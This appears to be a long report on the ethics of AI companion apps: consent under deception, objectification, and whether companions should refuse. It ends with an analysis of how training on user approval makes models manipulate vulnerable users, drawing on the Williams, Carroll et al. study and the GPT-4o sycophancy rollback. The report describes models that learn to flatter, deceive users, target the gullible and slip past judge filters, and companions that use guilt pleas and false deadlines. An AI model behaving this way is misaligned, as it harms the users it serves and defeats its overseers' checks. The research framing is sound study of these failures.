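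Jubb (2017), in *Consent and Deception*, thinks Dougherty is too hard on insincerity generally. If a landlord insists that his tenants sing in the shower every morning, a tenant who falsely promises to sing hardly does a grave wrong, even though the landlord would have turned her away without the promise. Jubb suggests that a lie can be acceptable when it protects an interest such as privacy or self-esteem, and that people who are about to be intimate with someone have good reason to protect themselves. He argues that impersonating a woman's lover is still seriously wrong, partly because it corrupts her relationship with her real lover and makes her break her promise to him.

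Bromwich and Millum agree with Dougherty that a seemingly trivial lie can void consent, but they reject his explanation. After a good first date, each person probably has some fact they have not mentioned that would put the other off, such as how they voted or their favourite television programme. If ignorance of any such fact voided consent, as Dougherty's theory implies, decent people would have to spend at least an hour discussing these facts before having sex. His theory would also count some regretted choices as violations. A woman who knowingly sleeps with a married man and feels terrible the next day did consent, even though she might well have refused had she known how she would feel.

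Their own explanation is that consent is invalid when one person controls the other's decision. If he lies about a fact that he has reason to believe would decide the matter for her, he controls her decision much as he would with a threat. Silence can do the same when it implies something false, as when a doctor lists a drug's side effects and leaves out a serious one. Candace knew no more about the skis than Courtney did and could not have controlled her in this way, so Courtney's consent was valid.

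They also have a good answer to Manson. A woman who learns that her lover is married is not comforted to hear that she would not have minded if her life had gone slightly differently, because he lied to her about something she does mind. The lie may be less cruel if her preference was weak, but that preference should still have settled the matter.

Tilton and Ichikawa question whether deal-breakers are the right test of consent. In one of their cases, Evelyn agrees to sex with a condom and Bryson secretly removes it. She is unbothered when she finds out, and she would have agreed to sex without one if he had asked. The missing condom was not a deal-breaker, so Dougherty's view implies that she consented. But she had agreed only to sex with a condom. Similarly, an operator that alters the terms of a service should ask its users, even if they would have said yes.

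Bromwich and Millum's account, with Tilton and Ichikawa's point about stated terms added, seems the best of these for judging an operator. The operator writes the persona, knows what it trains the system to do, and can see what users ask about, while a user can check almost none of this. The account also spares the operator from having to discover every user's private dislikes. It does tempt operators to avoid learning what users care about, and Bromwich and Millum recognise wilful ignorance as a worry. Jubb's defence of small lies is much weaker here. A shy person on a date may need to hide something to avoid embarrassment, but an AI companion has no embarrassment to avoid, and its operator's wish for revenue is not a comparable interest.

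### What the views imply for a chatbot

Some people are likely to treat it as a deal-breaker that an artificial partner is a machine, that its operator built it to keep them subscribed, or that it doesn't have the feelings it expresses. Suppose one of these facts would have stopped a user from going ahead, and the system told her the opposite. None of the philosophers was writing about chatbots, so the table extends their views to this case.

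| View | It is a machine | It is built to retain her | It does not feel what it says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dougherty | Void | Void | Void |
| Manson | Void if a strong deal-breaker, as it often would be | Void only if strong | Void only if strong |
| Jubb | Probably void | Unclear; the lie protects no personal interest | Unclear; more excusable between people |
| Bromwich and Millum | Void if the operator had reason to think it mattered | The same | The same |
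| Act or inducement | Void if a human partner is part of the act | Valid | Valid |

The views come closest to agreeing on whether consent is valid when someone is deceived about whether they are dealing with an AI. People who open a companion app generally know that they are talking to software, so this deception is a greater danger in sales calls, on dating sites and in messages that one person has an AI write to another.

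They differ on training a companion to keep users subscribed. A user may well realise that the company wants her money, just as a regular at a bar knows that the barman is paid to be friendly. She is less likely to realise that training has made the companion friendlier whenever she seems about to leave. If she asks whether it is trying to keep her subscribed and it denies this, the denial can invalidate her consent to continue, on Bromwich and Millum's account, because her question shows that the answer matters to her.

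Claims about feelings are harder to judge because nobody can prove what, if anything, a language model feels. But an operator can still deceive a user by claiming to know. If a user sincerely asks whether her AI companion loves her, it should tell her that it is a program and that the company has no good evidence that it feels love.

### Why one click is not enough

A companion app's terms of service may ask a new user to agree to at least four things at once: that the system will try to influence her, that the conversation may become romantic or sexual, that the company may use what she confides, and that the company may change the persona later.

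Consent to being influenced depends on what the person is being influenced to do, and why. A user who wants a system to encourage her to exercise has not agreed to let it encourage her to renew her subscription. She cannot meaningfully agree to that unless she knows that the company rewards the system for renewals.

Romantic or sexual escalation needs the user's consent at the time. Consent given a few days earlier isn't enough, and the user must be able to stop partway through a conversation. The terms of service can inform users that erotic chat is available, but accepting those terms doesn't count as consent to take part in it.

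It is difficult for a user to consent on the first day to how her intimate disclosures will be used, because she doesn't yet know what she will disclose. She may be glad that an AI companion remembers her separation but appalled that the company uses it to time a sales offer. Withdrawing consent also becomes less effective over time, because deleting a stored message is much easier than removing its effects from a model that has already learned from it.

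Changes to the persona lie furthest in the future, but a user can arguably accept them in advance. Tilton and Ichikawa borrow a case from the philosopher Hallie Liberto, in which a woman has sex knowing that there is a small chance of pregnancy, and becomes pregnant. She would have refused if she had known this would happen, but she did consent to the risk. Perhaps a user who has read that the companion's character may change has accepted a similar risk. But the pregnancy was luck, whereas the company decides to change the persona and could ask the user first. Manson's point about Bob doesn't help the company much either. Bob remains Bob whatever the donor wrongly believes about him, but a persona consists largely of its manner, its memories and its way of talking. If an update replaces most of these, it is doubtful that the user is still dealing with the partner she agreed to.

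Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could authorise her doctor to make every decision about her treatment, which is the best argument for accepting a single click as consent to everything. A user could presumably leave every decision to the operator too, but only if, like the patient, she understands that she is handing them over and intends to do so. Someone clicking through a screen to get to a chat usually does neither. The operator also profits from several of the choices the user would be giving up, whereas a doctor is supposed to decide for the patient's good.

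### Hard cases

Many users know that their AI companion is a program and enjoy pretending otherwise. Dougherty remarks that tall stories deceive none of the regulars in a pickup bar where nobody tells the truth. Similarly, a companion that declares its love in a game the user chose may deceive her no more than an actor does. Constant reminders that it is software would spoil something she is entitled to enjoy.

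But people can know a general truth and still be wrong about the details. A user may know that Mara is invented and yet believe that Mara's sadness reflects something real, or that Mara's recommendation of the premium plan is disinterested. Users also don't consent to flattery just because everyone expects companions to flatter. Dougherty points out that a type of fraud can become so common that people expect it, and its victims still have not consented. Consent to fiction therefore covers what happens in the story, but not the price, the use of the user's data, or the system's answer to a sincere question about what it is.

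Suppose a user asks her AI companion to shame her if she tries to text her husband after midnight. She chose both the goal and the method, and a company that refused would be treating her as less able to run her life than the client of a strict personal trainer. If she tells the companion to stop at one in the morning, it can remind her once of what she asked for, but then it should stop, even though she might say the next day that this was exactly when she needed it to go on. In medicine, a patient can withdraw consent however often she has given it. There is more reason to keep that rule here, because the company has a commercial interest in deciding which of her wishes is the real one. Her consent to pressure about texting her husband also doesn't allow the company to pressure her about her subscription.

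*Consent given while lonely or in crisis.* Being lonely does not make a person incompetent to consent. Lonely people validly join choirs, sign leases and go on dates, and an app that turned them away would insult them and might leave them lonelier. Badly wanting company also doesn't mean that someone else is controlling the person.

An operator can exploit a need it did not create, and a crisis can impair judgement. Bromwich and Millum describe a doctor whose patient seems confused after a head injury. The doctor has to check whether he is able to decide before accepting his agreement to a risky treatment, even if this takes time and money. Messages about panic or despair give an AI companion a similar reason to doubt a user's judgement. It can go on talking to the user, because conversation is easy to stop. But it shouldn't propose an annual plan or a first sexual conversation that night,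 or ask for wider use of her messages. If she really wants these things, waiting a day will do her little harm.

Consent is harder to judge when the AI system has helped shape the preference behind it. Suppose that in January a user wanted only friendly conversation from an AI companion. For months the companion has been a little warmer whenever she flirted, and by June she asks for an erotic relationship. Her friends, lovers and favourite novels have shaped her tastes too, and everyone's preferences form under some influence. Overruling what she wants now because she wanted something different in January could itself be disrespectful.

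If the system produced her approval, the approval is poor evidence that what the system did was acceptable. Bromwich and Millum object that, on Dougherty's theory, a person who stops minding a deal-breaker can make her earlier consent valid after the fact. That rule would be dangerous to apply to a system that can get people to stop minding. On their own account, consent depends on whether anyone illegitimately controlled the decision, up to and at the time she made it, and later changes of heart make no difference. We therefore need to examine what happened between January and June. If the companion never lied to her, if she could see that it was responding to her flirting, and if it stayed kind when she didn't flirt, her request in June is probably her own. If it went cold each time she talked about her friends, the request probably isn't her own.

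An operator might instead predict that the user will be happy with the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers patients who refuse treatments that a reliable algorithm or language model predicts they would be glad to have had. Existing practice gives those patients the final say. Similarly, a prediction that a user will be happy shouldn't count as her consent.

### The cancellation again

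The woman in the cancellation example is an adult, and a separation some months ago doesn't make her unable to consent. She has probably given valid consent to the conversations, since she knows what the app is and keeps coming back. She is much less likely to have consented to the companion's efforts to keep her subscribed, unless somebody told her that it is rewarded when she renews. When she writes that she is going to cancel, she withdraws her consent, and she doesn't have to give the company a reason.

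If she then renews, she gives new consent to further payments, and whether it is valid depends on how the companion got it. It is valid if she renews after the confirmation. It is also valid if she renews after the warning, provided that the companion warns her only once and tells her about any way to save her history. The deletion rule is a separate problem, because if nobody told her at the start that leaving would destroy months of her writing, she was always less free to withdraw than she thought.

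If the plea convinces her that the companion will suffer, it has misled her about something that was bound to affect her decision, and her consent is void. If she doesn't believe it but feels guilty anyway, it is less clear whether her consent is valid. Bromwich and Millum accept that pressure comes in degrees, and that its effect on consent depends on whether someone could reasonably be expected to resist it. Many adults could resist a sad message from a program. So her renewal might be valid even though the companion manipulated her, and an operator that removes only what would void consent could leave the plea in place.

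The false deadline voids her consent if it decided the matter, and the company's own figures suggest that it usually does. Using the invented rates, 5 of every 100 such users renew after the confirmation and 50 after the false deadline. At most 5 of those 50 would have renewed anyway, so at least

$$\frac{50 - 5}{50} = 90\%$$

of them renewed because of the message. Some may have responded to the mention of a discount more than to the deadline, which the company could find out by testing a truthful message about its prices. But a company with these figures cannot claim that it had no reason to think the lie mattered. It should offer to undo the renewals, including those of users who have not complained.

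An operator should be able to answer these questions before relying on a user's agreement. They don't apply when a user wants to stop, because that wish is valid regardless of the answers.

1. Which of her rights does the agreement waive: over her money, her private information, unwanted sexual messages, or a decision that is hers to make?
2. Is she an adult who is able to make this decision now? If something in the conversation suggests otherwise, has anyone checked?
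3. Could she say in her own words what the system is, what the company gains, and what she is allowing?
4. Has the system said or implied anything false about a fact that the company has reason to think would change her answer? Its own test results count as a reason.
5. Did guilt, a threat or a loss of warmth help to produce the answer?
6. Did she agree to this particular thing, for this purpose, or only to something broader?
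7. Can she step out of the fiction at any time and get a true answer?
8. Can she stop at any moment, without giving a reason and without a cost that nobody told her about?
9. If the system helped to form the wish she is acting on, could she see how it was doing so, and refuse?

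## Avoiding objectification

*Objectification* means treating a person as a thing. A company could objectify its users even if it removed every manipulative message from its companion app and got valid consent for everything it does. Suppose it truthfully tells new users that it ranks them by how much money they are likely to bring in and gives the least profitable ones a duller companion. The woman in the cancellation example agrees to this without being tricked or pressured, but she may still feel that the company treats her like stock in a warehouse.

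Critics also worry that someone who spends months with an AI partner that never refuses anything might come to expect the same of people.

### What it means to treat a person as a thing

The idea of objectification comes largely from Immanuel Kant. He thought that people's ability to choose their own goals by reasoning gives them a dignity that things lack, so it is wrong to treat anyone merely as a means. He also thought that, outside marriage, a lover uses the other person to satisfy an appetite and then discards her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* explains how the feminist writers Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin adopted Kant's idea but attributed objectification to inequality between men and women, sustained by pornography, rather than to sexual desire itself. They also argued that a woman's consent does not make it acceptable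 to use her, since she may agree only because she has few other options.

Nussbaum (1995), in *Objectification*, distinguishes seven ways of treating a person as a thing: instrumentality, denial of autonomy, inertness, fungibility, violability, ownership and denial of subjectivity. She regards objectification as a loose cluster of these, and although several usually occur together, one is sometimes enough for the word to apply. Even ordinary objects are not all treated in the same ways. People treat a ballpoint pen in nearly all seven. They also own Monet paintings and don't ask how the paintings feel, but they would not swap one for any other painting or let a child break it. Treating a pen in these ways isn't objectification, because the word applies only to treating something as a thing when it isn't one.

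Rae Langton later added three more features: reducing a person to her body, reducing her to her looks, and *silencing* her, which means treating her as if she could not speak.

Nussbaum denies that all objectification is bad. In her example, she uses her lover's stomach as a pillow while they lie in bed. This is acceptable if he consents (or is asleep and she reasonably believes he wouldn't mind), if it doesn't hurt him, and if she generally treats him as more than a pillow. She objects to treating someone primarily or merely as an instrument. The philosopher Leslie Green adds that people who are old, severely disabled or long unemployed often fear most that they are no longer of use to anyone.

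Nussbaum is still wary of instrumentality, because it tends to lead to the other features of objectification. Once slave-owners had decided that a person was a tool, they found it easy to stop asking what she felt, and then to think they could do as they liked with her body.

### The user as a set of levers

A companion app can express all seven features through ordinary product decisions.

| Feature | The company treats the user as | A design choice that expresses it |
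|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | A tool for its purposes | Rewarding the model for renewals and for nothing the user cares about |
| Denial of autonomy | Unable to decide for herself | Answering a clear request to cancel with a series of offers |
| Inertness | Having no agency | Predicting what she will do instead of asking her, and giving her no control over the companion's memory or pace |
| Fungibility | Interchangeable | Judging a feature only by average retention |
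| Violability | Having no boundaries | Bringing up a subject that she has asked the companion to leave alone |
| Ownership | Something to buy and sell | Selling her conversations, or handing her history to a new owner without asking |
| Denial of subjectivity | Having no feelings that count | Testing pleas on her without finding out how they made her feel |

A product manager can make every one of these choices without despising users, just by seeing them mainly as lines on a chart, where a contented subscriber and a guilty one are interchangeable. Treating people as interchangeable isn't always wrong, though. A helpline does this when it answers callers in order, and Nussbaum thinks it can be compatible with respecting people's autonomy, as long as each person is interchangeable with other autonomous people and not with things.

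Denial of subjectivity is easy to miss in an AI companion because the software may track the user's feelings closely. But as Nussbaum points out, using a person effectively as a tool can require attention to her experiences. A model that detects a user's sadness in order to time a discount is still using her. A reviewer should find out whether her feelings ever count against the company's goal, for example whether the company changes anything when its records show that she is regularly distressed after long sessions, even if the change reduces revenue.

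Langton's idea of silencing fits the cancellation well. When the user writes that she is going to cancel, the app may label the message a "churn risk" and start a retention routine. It then treats her words as data about her. Of the four replies, only the confirmation simply treats what she wrote as a decision.

A retention system can also make people more like its model of them. Langton, building on work by Sally Haslanger, describes how men with power can want women to be submissive, make them so, and then take their submissiveness for a fact about women's nature. The men have made the world fit their beliefs instead of forming beliefs that fit the world. Something similar could happen at a company that makes AI companions. Its model predicts that recently separated users respond to neediness, so the companion acts needy with them, and after some months they do find it harder to leave.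 The next batch of data then seems to confirm that separated people are dependent. Before concluding anything about what such users are like, an analyst should compare them with similar users who never got the needy messages.

An AI system can have a warm persona and still objectify its users. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, call relationships with AI "layered" because the provider shapes what looks like a relationship between two parties. For example, an AI persona called Mara may ask about a user's day and remember the name of the user's sister. The company behind Mara may be selling the user's answers, and reading the transcripts will not reveal this.

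The pillow example shows how much use of people is acceptable. A company that charges for a service uses its customers as a means to make money, as a baker does. Testing two colours for a button is also harmless, because users wouldn't mind and it doesn't hurt them. Users would mind a test of which plea keeps the most people from leaving, and it would hurt them. Nussbaum's remaining condition, that the relationship as a whole treats the person as more than an instrument, is the hardest for a business to meet. A company can check this by asking when it last gave up revenue because a feature was bad for its users. If nobody can think of a case, the company probably treats its users merely as a means.

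### Partners that never refuse

If an AI companion is a thing, using it as one does not objectify it, but its users might come to objectify the people it resembles. Langton suggested that when men sexually use objects, such as pornography, as women, they tend to use real women as objects. Deborah Cameron and Elizabeth Frazer objected that such arguments present men as imitating what they see, unable to interpret it critically. Green doubted that pornography is special, since parents, television and fashion also teach that women are there to be used.

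Most of the philosophical debate about artificial partners has concerned sex robots. Kathleen Richardson, who founded the Campaign Against Sex Robots, wants nobody to build them. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a literature review, reports that she compares them to female sex slaves and argues that selling them promotes the sex trade. Other writers covered by the review think that sex robots could relieve loneliness and that designers should make them safer. Richardson's comparison fits chatbots less well because they have no bodies, but people who subscribe to an obedient chatbot girlfriend are still paying for a woman's imagined willingness.

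Lily Frank and Sven Nyholm are more hopeful. In *Robot sex and consent* (2017), they ask whether consent between a robot and a human is conceivable, possible and desirable. They conjecture that if a robot and a human could both consent, sex between the two might set a good example for sex between humans. No current robot can consent, but a designer might try to get some of the same benefit by having an artificial partner act out consent, which would include sometimes declining.

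Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, argues that if a robot that looks like a woman can refuse sex, some users will carry on regardless and so act out a rape. If it always agrees, it represents a woman who never refuses, and the idea that women are always available for sex itself encourages rape. Sparrow concludes that there may be no ethical way to build sex robots modelled on women. The problem remains even if a user insists that he desires the robot only as a robot, because what an act represents depends on how the community understands it. To avoid this, Sparrow suggests making the robot look so much like a machine that sex with it represents only sex with a machine.

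The philosopher John Danaher examined whether the law should ban acting out rape with robots. He was reluctant to claim that this leads to real rape, because he found too little evidence. Sparrow finds the claim convincing but does not rely on it. Drawing partly on Danaher, he argues that a person who enjoys acting out a rape shows a vicious character even if he never harms anyone. He doubts that treating a robot well shows a good character, because patting a robot dog doesn't make anyone kind. If he is right, practising consent with a machine does not in itself make someone more respectful, though it might still improve how they behave.

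Many people find it less troubling when couples act out rape by agreement than when someone acts it out with a robot. Mulert (2026) argues that this is because the partners discuss limits beforehand, agree on a safe word that stops everything, and look after each other afterwards. These practices affirm the consent that the scene pretends to violate. A machine can't provide such a setting, because it has no limits of its own for the user to respect. Mulert therefore concludes that acting out rape with a robot is always wrong, but that doing so with a consenting partner can be permissible.

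Another objection to artificial refusal is that it falsely implies that the AI is a subject. Mulert observes that neither a child nor a sock can consent, but that this matters only for the child. An AI companion that says it isn't in the mood implies that it has moods, which conflicts with the honesty about feelings that valid consent requires.

Sparrow's dilemma is less severe for a chatbot than for a robot. A user can keep using a robot's body after it has said no, but nothing happens in a written scene unless the software writes it or lets the user write it. If the companion declines and the scene ends there, the user has acted out being turned down. Designers can easily undermine this by adding a button that requests another reply, because a user can press it until the companion says yes and learn roughly the opposite of the intended lesson.

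These arguments assume that the machine experiences nothing, as Sparrow and Mulert both state. If an AI system had experiences and interests, ignoring its refusal could wrong the system itself. Sparrow adds that such a system might not care about sex, since its psychology need not resemble ours. The reasons for restraint given here concern people, and they apply whether or not the system has experiences.

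### Evidence of carry-over to people

There is too little evidence to show whether always-willing companions make their users treat people worse or better. Much of the argument relies on older research into pornography and violent video games, where Sparrow reports that thousands of studies have not produced a consensus. He finds it plausible that pairing an act with pleasure makes people want to do it, since advertisers spend billions on the same principle. Others reply that acting out a fantasy makes people less likely to pursue it with a real person. The realism of robots supports both sides, because a lifelike experience might be better training for the real act or might make its ugliness harder to ignore.

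Mulert calls the evidence that such robots increase sexual violence inconclusive at best, but cites 2017 papers by Danaher and Sparrow, so the assessment is not new. *Sex Lex Machina*, a law review essay on sex robots, also said that their effect on human relationships was unknown, and that they might train people to be more respectful. Earp and colleagues warn that AI partners could create unrealistic expectations that carry over into human relationships, but this is a prediction from a theoretical analysis.

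Recent studies of people who have AI partners are small and weren't designed to measure carry-over. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang et al., 2026) draws on more than 62 hours of interviews with 30 people from a Chinese-language community who were in romantic relationships with AI. It concludes that a companion that offers no friction intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in, with both good and bad effects on their life. This would explain why the same app seems to help one person and harm another. But the study had no comparison group, and people still active in such a community may differ from those who gave up.

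*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41,867 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. It finds that users' beliefs about a companion's agency affect whether they feel obliged to treat it respectfully. So at least some people don't treat their AI partner as a mere object. This also creates a difficulty for designers, because a user who is courteous only because she believes somebody is there may stop being courteous once the companion honestly tells her that this is doubtful. Eleven of the 13 interviewees were women, and most of the posts came from a forum about AI boyfriends, so the study tells us little about the men Langton, Richardson and Sparrow focus on.

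A better study would randomly assign willing adults to an AI companion that always agrees, one that sometimes declines, or no companion, and follow them for several months. Researchers should also ask the participants' partners, dates or friends how the participants behave, since people are poor judges of how considerate they are. Until someone does this, there are no good grounds for a company to advertise that its companion teaches respect, or for a critic to say that science has shown the opposite.

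### What to build, and what it costs

An AI companion should be able to decline, and its reasons should be true. It can say that the app doesn't write scenes of a certain kind, or that the user asked it last week not to flirt after midnight, rather than claim to have a headache. Inside a story that the user has chosen, a character can have preferences and turn people down. When that happens, the software shouldn't write a continuation in which the user forces the character, or offer a new reply in which the character agrees. The companion should stay friendly after declining, since coldness would pressure the user. The company should also check that refusals don't increase spending. If they do, the model may have learned to use refusals to get users to spend more.

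An AI system's tone has to fit its role. Earp and colleagues imagine a lonely, depressed user whose chatbot replies that it can't discuss personal matters and changes the subject. This is a reasonable limit for a maths tutor but looks like a fault in a mental-health app. Likewise, a companion that has encouraged someone to confide in it for months shouldn't refuse them as briskly as a bank's chatbot could.

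Refusals have downsides for users. Some people like these products because they can't be rejected there, and for people with social anxiety, that may be what makes practice possible. Adults who enjoy fantasies of force would lose a private pleasure that nobody has shown leads to harm. The case for refusing them therefore rests on what the scene expresses about women and on the user's character, and people who reject those arguments will think the rule is too strict.

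Sudden changes to a chatbot do the most harm. Pang and colleagues report that when Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play in February 2023, moderators of its Reddit forum pinned links to suicide hotlines, and users described grief like that of losing a human partner. The company later restored the feature for existing users. Users of general-purpose chatbots found new restrictions and model changes more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public, according to Lee and colleagues. A company should therefore set its limits before people form attachments and announce later changes well in advance.

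A companion app also shouldn't sell compliance. If a companion declines a request and the app then offers a premium plan that removes the refusal, the user learns that paying can overcome a no. The same goes for virtual gifts that make a reluctant character affectionate. A company can still charge for a better voice, a longer memory or access to adult stories, as long as it says beforehand what the plan includes and payment never reverses an answer the companion has given. The company will lose some revenue, probably from its keenest customers. Users who want complete control over a character won't get it, although they can still choose the character's personality at the start.

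A company also should not offer a persona modelled on a real person without that person's permission. Changing the name and face isn't enough because, as Sparrow acknowledges, a machine can also represent someone through its way of speaking or its role in the user's life. Suppose the woman in the cancellation example pastes in two years of her husband's messages and asks the companion to be him. It will speak in his manner and agree to things he would refuse, and he has no say in this. This is close to what Langton means by silencing. If the persona is sexual, it also crosses a boundary he would very likely want to keep. Permission for one use doesn't cover others, so an actress who licenses her voice for audiobooks has not agreed to its use for an AI girlfriend.

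This rule would disappoint fans who want to talk to a singer they love, and it would be hardest on bereaved people, because the person they lost may never have been asked for permission. A short satirical sketch of a politician is much less of a problem than a lasting intimate replica, and a company could allow it. The woman may also have a good reason for her request, such as wanting to rehearse a hard conversation about money. The companion can help her prepare by suggesting objections her husband might raise, or by playing an invented man with the same worries. A company can refuse uploaded messages and requests for named individuals, and remove a persona when someone complains, but it will not catch every user who describes her husband from memory and gives only a first name.

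## Choosing a goal: how social rewards produce manipulation

A company can forbid its AI companion to plead, invent deadlines or sell a way around a refusal. But if it keeps rewarding the model for renewals, training will continue to favor messages that break those rules, because they bring in money.

### Why it pays to change the person

In the cancellation example, training favoured whichever reply brought in the most renewals, because the algorithm that adjusts the model receives only the reward. The reward may be high because the reply gave the user something she wanted, or because it changed her by making her feel guilty, giving her a false belief or teaching her to rely on the companion.

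Honest service can raise the reward only up to a point. If an app isn't worth its price to a user, no honest message will reliably get her to renew, and the only way left to raise the reward is to alter what she believes or feels. When training adds up rewards over many conversations, such a change can also be rewarded later. A companion app that discourages a user from seeing her friends in March may get no reward for it that month but get more renewals from April on.

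Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, which is the average reward over all users and all the replies that the model might send them:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{u} P(u) \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid u)\, R(u, y)$$

Here $P(u)$ is the share of users of type $u$, $\pi(y \mid u)$ is the probability that the model sends such a user the reply $y$, and $R(u, y)$ is the average reward that reply gets from users of this type. The model can reply differently to each type, so $J$ is highest when each user gets the reply with the highest average reward from users of her type.

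Suppose the reward is a rating between 0 and 1, and that 2% of users respond well to manipulation:

| | 98% of users | 2% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Manipulative reply | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Three policies then have these average rewards:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{always honest:}\quad & 0.98 \times 0.7 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.696 \\
\text{always manipulative:}\quad & 0.98 \times 0.2 + 0.02 \times 0.9 = 0.214 \\
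\text{manipulate only the 2\%:}\quad & 0.98 \times 0.7 + 0.02 \times 0.9 = 0.704
\end{aligned}$$

The policy that earns the highest average reward manipulates only the vulnerable users. This raises the average by just 0.008, but in an app with a million users it means manipulating 20,000 people.

The company would probably not notice. Suppose each rating is the probability of a thumbs-up, and the company runs an A/B test, which gives two groups of users different versions of the product. It would need roughly 50,000 users in each group to detect a difference of 0.008 reliably. If it did detect the difference, it would conclude that the manipulative version was better.

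To target vulnerable users, the model has to recognise them. If the probability that a user is vulnerable is $p$, the manipulative reply earns more when

$$0.2(1-p) + 0.9p > 0.7(1-p) + 0.5p, \quad\text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{5}{9} \approx 0.56.$$

Since only 2% of users are vulnerable, a cue has to be about 61 times as common among them as among everyone else to raise $p$ that high. One message will rarely contain such a cue, but months of stored conversation might. So the memory that makes a companion pleasant to talk to also makes it easier to target vulnerable users.

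### A demonstration with simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear demonstration that training can produce such a policy. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose earlier safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their tests. They then trained it on *gameable feedback*, which is approval that a system can get by harming or misleading the person who gives it.

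Their training method was a form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Many other methods need someone to compare two replies to the same message, but users of a real product usually just give one reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. KTO can use such labels, making replies marked good more likely and replies marked bad less likely. Williams and colleagues repeated it in rounds:

1. The current model talks to thousands of simulated users.
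2. A second language model plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. KTO adjusts the model on these examples, and the adjusted model starts the next round.

They did this in four settings, at first assuming that every user gave gameable feedback.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
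|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to give in to a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft | Encourage it |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but cannot see that the booking tool has failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion while asking something | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

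The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice.

Most people in therapy would presumably not reward that, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixed population. Some users came with notes describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and gave gameable feedback, while the rest came across as independent and gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

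The model could learn to target gameable users without being told they were gullible. In a follow-up in which half the users were gameable, the notes mentioned only a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called them gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

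### Why filters and standard tests missed it

One possible remedy is to have another model filter out harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried four versions of this, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The filters often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best, and filtering backfired in the booking setting. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer people away from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge's input showed that the booking had failed, and its instructions defined hiding an error from the user as deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

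The 2% example helps explain this. Suppose a judge catches a manipulative reply with probability $d$ and each catch costs the model a penalty $c$. Manipulating a vulnerable user still pays as long as

$$0.9 - dc > 0.5, \quad\text{that is, as long as } dc < 0.4.$$

If the judge catches half of the manipulative replies, a penalty above 0.8 is enough to outweigh the reward they earn. A subtler tactic that earns the same reward but is caught only one time in twenty requires a penalty above 8, so training favours the tactics the judge is worst at recognising.

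Williams and colleagues also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. The examples did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which made it look safer than it was.

Those tests were poor at finding the problem. Two measured sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests, and one measured toxic language. Training on gameable feedback often left the scores unchanged, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the differences disappeared. This isn't surprising, because the sycophancy tests consist of quiz questions and requests for opinions on poems and arguments, and don't include situations such as a gullible user asking whether to bother quitting smoking.

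Reading the model's reasoning didn't help much either. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always described the harmful advice as good for the user, so a reviewer who trusted the reasoning would have concluded that nearly all of the advice was well meant. This is weak evidence about the model's intent, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model actually arrives at a reply.

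### How far simulated feedback can be trusted

The researchers put the vulnerability into their simulated users, so the experiment can't show how many real people reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that some details are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took a harmful action then had a good experience, which improved their later ratings. A language model also made most of the judgments about what counted as harm.

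Conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried up to ten, but training became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm. The study therefore provides little evidence about a companion that influences someone over several months. Similar training also produced harmful behavior in another family of models, Gemma-2, including one with 27 billion weights, but these models are small by current standards.

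The experiment shows that if a few users reward harmful replies and the model can identify them, even a fairly simple training method will teach the model to exploit them. Such users very likely exist, because people sometimes rate a reply before they see its consequences. For example, a customer who has just been told that her flight is booked has no reason to press thumbs-down, even if it isn't.

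Paid raters can be misled too, but Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the particular rater who will score its reply. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't tailor them to one person's weaknesses. When users rate their own AI companion, it could tailor its tricks to them because they have already told it a great deal about themselves.

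### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, after only a few days of use. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of how rewarding user approval can contribute to sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. In the update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also found that ChatGPT's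 memory of a user sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

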